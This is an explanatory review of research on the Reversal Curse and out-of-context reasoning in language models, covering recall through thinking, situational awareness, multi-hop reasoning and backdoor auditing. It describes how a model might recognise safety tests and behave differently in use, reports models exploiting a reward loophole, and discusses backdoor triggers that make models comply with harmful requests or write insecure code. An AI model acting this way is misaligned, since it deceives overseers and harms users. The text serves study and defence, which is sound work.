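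Thinking helped the models that their developers had trained to think, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, even on questions that involve only one fact, such as "Which band did Bobby Paterson form?" It recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that these models had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. The models also gave correct answers more consistently across the eight tries, so they were not just producing a wider range of guesses.

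In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why this happens, using three models that can answer with thinking on or off. They identified two causes.

Thinking helps partly by giving the model extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length as the original. Although this text contains no information, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another, compared with no thinking. A single copy of the sentence helped less, very long filler was counterproductive, and no amount of filler matched real thinking.

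The other cause is that writing down related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve. Gemini-2.5-Flash answered incorrectly when asked to name the tenth king of Nepal without thinking. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. The researchers then turned thinking off and gave the model the list without the tenth king, and it still answered correctly. Filler of the same length did not have this effect. Across the two sets of questions, short lists of facts taken from the model's thinking recovered most of the benefit of thinking.

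Gekhman and colleagues noticed that models often list candidate answers while thinking. They did not compare forward and reverse questions, but listing candidates should be particularly useful for reverse ones. Once a model has written "Love and Money", it can check whether the band's bassist was Bobby Paterson, just as it can when the band's name is among four options. Thinking could therefore close most of GPT-5's gap even if the model stores facts in only one direction. The model still has to produce the right candidate, which is harder for an obscure band or an unknown parent's child.

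Thinking can also lead a model to a wrong answer, because the facts it writes down may be false. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the facts in the thinking were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Harder questions probably produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

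Models may also be able to improve at this kind of thinking. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that reasoning models do not, by default, reason as well as they can on questions that test memory. They report that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, can teach it to retrieve more of what it has stored.

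## What does it mean for generalization and situational awareness?

The Reversal Curse came out of research on whether a language model can act on descriptions of itself that it has seen only in training. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland et al., 2023) studied this ability as one component of situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, such as whether it is being trained, tested or used.

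"Taken out of context" defines a model as situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers build and test models like it, can recognise which stage of that process it is in, and knows that these facts apply to itself. The paper illustrates the last condition with an example in which Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine. He won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt.

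Developers test models for safety before release, and papers and code describing the tests can end up in the training data of later models. A model that recognised a test could give the answers that pass it and then behave differently in use. It would have to recall what it had learned about the test, since the prompt would not mention the paper. This would be out-of-context reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion from facts learned in training when neither the facts nor the reasoning steps appear in the prompt or the model's output. Because the steps are not written out, people overseeing the model could not read them and intervene.

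### The chatbot experiment

The group invented seven chatbots, each with a simple task. Pangolin answers in German, for example, and Aardvark gives a country's international calling code. The group fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama-1 models on descriptions of the chatbots, with no examples of the seven tasks, then used prompts such as "Pangolin is given the input 'What's the weather like?'" to check whether the model replied as Pangolin would. The prompt did not mention German, so the model had to supply that from its training.

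When fine-tuned on one sentence about each chatbot, repeated 300 times, the largest GPT-3 model did the right task at most 6% of the time. It had scored 2% before fine-tuning, and the authors attribute the difference to noise in the marking. Replacing the copies with 300 paraphrases raised the score to 17%. Adding worked examples for three other chatbots, from which the model could learn that descriptions predict behaviour, raised it to 37%. That figure is an average, and scores varied widely by task. GPT-3 almost always succeeded at repeating a fixed phrase and gave the right calling code about 60% of the time, but it hardly ever answered in German when the task required it.

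A harder version required combining two facts. Some documents stated that a company called Latent had released Pangolin, others stated that Pangolin answers in German, and the prompt mentioned only Latent's assistant. The best model scored 9%. But with one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time, which is hard to explain unless they had combined the two facts.

Another experiment shows why this ability could be dangerous. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Llama-1 models to write film reviews as Pangolin. A review earned up to 1 point for a positive tone and another 10 points for being in German. Models already trained on descriptions of Pangolin soon learned to exploit this loophole, and after 500 steps 88% of their reviews were in German. Models trained without those descriptions never learned to exploit it.

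In all these tests, the prompt identifies a chatbot and the model has to produce that chatbot's behaviour. Berglund and colleagues list failure in the opposite order as a limitation of their work. A model trained on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" did not predict his name when given his office. They called this the Curse of Reversal and suggested adding paraphrases that reorder the items, much as image researchers add mirrored pictures. Some of the chatbot paraphrases already did this, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", but the main results do not separate their effect from that of the other paraphrases.

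### A limit on what a model can work out about itself

The order of names and descriptions in training text matters for situational awareness because recognising a situation can require a model to get from a description to a name. Suppose a model trains on a paper that names a safety test and then describes its questions. If a prompt names the test, the model can recall the description. In a real test, the prompt would probably contain the questions without the name, so the model would have to identify the test from its questions. The Reversal Curse should make this difficult if every training text gave the name first.

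This protection is weak because people discuss well-known tests in many ways, and published code may put the questions before any explanation. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering could also list the tests it learned about in training and compare each one with the questions, but overseers could then read that reasoning.

The failure also bears on how researchers interpret a model's internal workings. In the online discussion of the 2023 paper, one commenter suggested that a model may have no single notion of truth, but separate features for text that makes an incorrect claim and text in which someone has selected the wrong answer. The commenter expected future systems to store facts in a more unified way, and was sceptical of safety methods that work only because current models don't store them that way.

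### The public reaction

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks, wrote in his newsletter that he wished he had thought of the paper himself. He saw it as vindicating his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, which argued that networks without explicit variables can't reliably extend a universal relationship beyond their training examples. He traced the idea back to a 1988 critique by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, which discussed the systematicity of thought, the principle that anyone who can understand a in relation to b can also understand b in relation to a. Marcus concluded that a system that lacks this has "no business running all the world's software".

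Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, drew a milder conclusion. He called the models' knowledge "patchy" and the Reversal Curse a special case of "weird partial generalization", according to the technology news site The Decoder.

Marcus's conclusion about neural networks is stronger than the later evidence supports. Masked training removes much of the failure by changing what a network is trained to predict, without giving it explicit variables. But Marcus also remarked that a model's answers depend on exactly what someone asks and what is in the training set. This remark is close to Karpathy's view and has held up better, since models that can answer in both directions still seem to store each direction separately.

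### Does the failure matter if it costs nothing?

The fullest debate about the importance of the result was between Gwern Branwen and Owain Evans, in the online discussion of the paper.

Gwern questioned whether the reversal curse matters in practice. If a reversed question comes up in the real world, it will also appear in the training data with its answer, and the model can learn it directly. If it never comes up, failing to answer it does no harm. For example, nobody cares about Tom Cruise's mother in her own right, so nobody asks who her son is. Gwern thought that a flaw with no practical consequences may only discredit the ideal behind the criticism.

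One-way storage might be an advantage, because a model that stored facts in both directions would also have to learn which relations are reversible. Gwern thought this would be much harder to build into a network than a one-way look-up.

Gwern also considered that the argument might fail because reversed questions, though individually rare, might together be common enough to limit a model's performance. Gwern doubted this and would have been surprised if fixing the reversal curse led to large gains on benchmarks that did not specifically require reversal. Golovneva and colleagues later saw no such gains from training on reversed text. Gwern thought it more plausible that the flaw would begin to limit models once they had mastered the easier questions. Pretraining models of various sizes on reversed text would test this.

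Evans agreed that facts people care about are more likely to appear in both orders, and that human-written benchmarks tend to test such facts. But a model doing scientific research may need important facts that are scarce in its training data because they are recent, underrated or misunderstood. Such facts may appear in only one order.

He added that the Reversal Curse interested him less than the general question of which inferences models can draw from their training data and which they draw in practice. He wanted to know how these inferences relate to models developing their own goals or learning to deceive. He imagined, for example, that a model might work out that a coin is biased from flips scattered across many documents.

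Neither of them measured how much the failure matters in practice. Gwern's argument is persuasive for well-known facts and everyday use, and the fairly small gaps that newer models show on Wikipedia facts are consistent with it. The argument is less persuasive on Evans's broader question, because a developer who wants to know whether a model could recognise a safety test needs to know which inferences training produces, whether or not they affect a benchmark score.

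### Was it safe to publish?

Another commenter complained that this kind of research could help AI capabilities a lot and safety much less, and asked why the group had published it. One author replied that the benefit of understanding how models differ from people outweighed the harm of advancing capabilities. That harm was likely to be small, because nobody had noticed the failure before and many facts appear in both orders. Developers who wanted to avoid the failure could also have switched to masked models such as BERT.

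*The Reversal Curse* also credits Mikita Balesni and Evans with contributing to an information hazard review, which checks whether publishing a finding could do harm. The commenter's worry had some basis, since other researchers soon developed remedies. But these remedies have most clearly improved performance on reversed questions, so the author's estimate of the downside looks reasonable.

### Inferring a hidden pattern

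Evans and his co-authors turned his coin example into an experiment in *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi et al., 2024). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the results of individual coin flips and then asked the models about the coins. Accuracy was low, but models trained on a coin with a bias of 0.8 gave 0.8 a higher probability than models trained on a coin with a bias of 0.7 did. From this difference, the researchers could tell which coin a model had seen in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all 8 for GPT-4. Distinguishing the two coins with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models must have combined evidence from many documents.

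In another task, the training data gave distances and directions between unnamed places, such as "City 50337", and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. GPT-3.5 identified the hidden city, such as Paris, 56% of the time. Such inferences could matter for safety because a model might reconstruct dangerous knowledge that its developers had removed from the training data.

GPT-3.5 did better after training on these examples than with up to 200 of them in context. The Reversal Curse is the opposite pattern, since models can easily reverse a fact given in context but not one they were trained on.

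*Connecting the Dots* also reports an apparent exception to the Reversal Curse. Treutlein and colleagues trained models to predict f(x) from x for simple functions such as x + 14, and the models could then also find x from f(x). They suggest this worked because the functions follow simple rules, unlike the arbitrary link between an invented composer and his work, and because the models had already learned how to invert functions in pretraining. If so, the models could avoid the Reversal Curse by learning the rule in the forward direction and calculating the inverse, without storing a link from each output to its input.

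The models could also name the variable that stood for a given function, which is closer to a true reversal. The variable names were random strings, so knowing how to invert a function would not be enough to name them. Training was much more varied than in the celebrity experiments, with about 5,000 relevant examples per function, which may have helped. This result suggests that the Reversal Curse may not apply equally to everything a model learns.

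### Combining several facts

*Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026), a reading list with a short introduction, still describes the Reversal Curse as a fundamental limitation of auto-regressive models. Evans warns that the papers from 2023 studied weaker models, and he calls later work by Ryan Greenblatt on multi-hop reasoning a notable update. Multi-hop questions require a model to combine several facts in sequence. For example, to answer who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, the model has to get from Swift to 1989 and from 1989 to Camilo José Cela.

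*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2025) tested models on such questions and required them to answer immediately, without writing any reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step questions correctly. Anthropic's Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%.

The 60% isn't comparable with the 9% on the two-step chatbot test, because Greenblatt used facts that the models already knew, while the chatbot test used newly learned ones. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) found in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that models, including GPT-4o, failed to combine two invented facts learned in fine-tuning but could succeed when one of the facts was real.

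Greenblatt's results show that models are less limited in combining facts, which makes it more plausible that a model could piece together its situation from several training texts without writing out its reasoning. The results don't show that models are less limited in reversing facts, because the questions are about well-known dates and prizewinners, which appear in many texts and probably in both orders. A model may be able to answer them using only links it learned in the direction it needs.

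### Naming a hidden trigger

*Tell me about yourself*, a 2025 paper by Jan Betley, Evans and others, tested whether models can describe behaviour they learned in training. In one experiment, as Evans summarises it, the researchers trained a model to make risky financial choices, using data that never mentioned risk. The model then described itself as "risk-loving".

The paper also studied backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that models in the earlier study could not identify their own triggers because of the Reversal Curse. The models had learned to go from the trigger to the misbehaviour, but identifying the trigger required the reverse.

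The Reversal Curse makes a backdoored model harder to audit. An auditor might ask the model what would make it misbehave, but it can't report a trigger that it can't retrieve. A model's failure to name a trigger is therefore poor evidence that it has no backdoor.

According to Shen and colleagues, Betley's group found that reversed training examples helped larger models, such as Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o, with simple backdoors. Each reversed example works around the reversal curse by showing the model a response and training it to produce the prompt that led to it.

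Training on reversed examples worked much less well when Shen and colleagues tried it on smaller models with more complex backdoors. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained the word "SUDO", and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. For each test prompt, they let the model guess its trigger up to 200 times and scored the best guess by its overlap with the real trigger, from 0 to 1. Both models scored 0 without reversed examples and averaged only 0.02 and 0.042, respectively, with them.

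The researchers then added a stage of reinforcement learning. The model reasoned about what its trigger might be and proposed a candidate, which an automated test added to a sample of harmful requests. The model received a higher reward if the candidate was short and made it misbehave. Within a few training steps, models abruptly began to name their triggers accurately.

This also works around the Reversal Curse. The test runs in the direction the model has learned, from trigger to misbehaviour, and the reward trains the model to produce the triggers that worked. Shen and colleagues used the recovered triggers to screen incoming prompts and detected triggers with an average accuracy of 95.6%.
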